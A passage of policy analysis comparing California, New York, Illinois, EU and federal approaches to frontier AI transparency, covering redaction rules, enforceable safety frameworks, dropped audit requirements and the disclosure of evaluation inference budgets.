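California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. This description is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn that something is missing.

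But the safeguard covers only redactions, so a developer that never included the token limit in its summary doesn't have to explain the omission. Legally requiring developers to publish the limit would help even if the law allowed exceptions, because any developer that withheld it would have to say so and give a reason.

Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might apply if a developer presented a low score as evidence of safety while knowing that the model scored much higher with a larger budget. It doesn't apply to statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that never ran the larger test could argue that its statement met this standard, so the ban doesn't necessarily give developers a reason to run larger tests.

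### Voluntary policies that become enforceable

According to the California law's findings, major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but some weren't reporting consistently or fully enough. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as does New York's. In California, a developer can face a penalty for breaking a commitment in its framework, even one the state would never have required.

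A voluntary commitment on budgets could become enforceable if a developer included it in its framework. For example, if the framework promised to publish the token limit for every cyber test, leaving one out would be a violation. However, a developer can reduce its legal risk by making fewer and vaguer promises. It can also change the framework, although it must publish material changes and a justification within 30 days.

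Developers' voluntary reports can contain much more than the state laws require. OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework sets its capability thresholds, published the number of questions, the threshold and the score for each of four biology tests of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has let METR publish reviews of parts of its Risk Reports, though California doesn't require outside review. These practices give readers better evidence, but a developer can drop them without breaking these state laws unless it has made them part of its legally required framework.

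### Audit requirements that lawmakers dropped

Lawmakers in California and New York also considered mandatory audits. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required safety protocols before training began, a way to shut models down, and third-party audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though a California Legislature analysis quotes him as agreeing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

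The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". In 2025 the committee added a requirement for annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

New York's law changed in a similar way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a requirement for annual independent audits, with a redacted summary for the public. Officials would also have had access to unredacted safety protocols. But Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment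 replaced the original article with ten sections, none of them devoted to audits. Its transparency section requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model.

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry and left the law close to California's.

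The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out key performance indicators and strengthens the reporting commitments instead. This makes the Code easier to adapt as testing methods improve, but leaves signatories without a numerical standard for an adequate inference budget.

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that disclosure doesn't work well if nobody checks it. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report by Newsom's experts, which cites tobacco companies as an industry that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The group expects officials to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases without outside verification. Its prediction is plausible for evaluations, because a summary that describes a careless test as thorough may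 look the same as an honest one.

### Cost, trade secrets and conflicting rules

The cost objection is strongest for audits, which need qualified people independent of the developers. California's proposed delay until 2030 and Illinois's until 2028 both reflect the need for preparation. Supporters reply that these laws apply to very few companies, and the revenue limit exempts small ones from the main duties. The EU similarly lets smaller companies provide less detail.

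Publishing an inference budget costs little, since the developer had to choose one before running the test. Running a matched-budget baseline costs money if the developer hasn't already done it. Ten attempts by an older model at each of AISI's cyber tasks would cost about $7,100, as calculated earlier, plus staff time. That is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although matching budgets in human trials could cost far more.

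Lawmakers have addressed concerns about trade secrets by allowing broad redactions and confidential reporting. The EU can ask for more detail than the states partly because the AI Office must protect what it receives. This confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the regulator noticed a weak comparison. Publishing a short list of test conditions alongside the confidential report would give researchers something to check without exposing training methods or dangerous questions.

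Developers also object to following different rules in each state. The California, New York and Illinois laws are now similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. The laws still differ on reporting deadlines, oversight and audits, but a developer can probably use one transparency report for all three. Much of this consistency came from New York moving its law closer to California's, which was less demanding.

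Governments can also reduce duplication by accepting compliance with each other's rules. California can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on reporting incidents, but it has no such arrangement for evaluations. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers as complying with its main duty if they agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Readers in Illinois might then have to rely on a report that only the EU's AI Office had seen.

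### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace these state laws with a federal standard, and SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. New York and Illinois still completed their laws in 2026, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 110–0.

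Some developers have supported state regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, arguing that the law would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. A company that already follows these practices has relatively little to lose from such a law and may benefit if less open competitors have to disclose more. Its support is better evidence that the required disclosures are manageable than that they are sufficient.

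Whether pre-emption would improve or weaken disclosure depends on the federal standard. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would spare developers from tracking separate state rules, but if it also barred stricter state requirements, it could end Illinois's audits before they begin. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard because it would establish nationwide transparency without a strong requirement for outside verification. A federal law that set minimum requirements would leave states free to add audits or require developers to publish their inference budgets.
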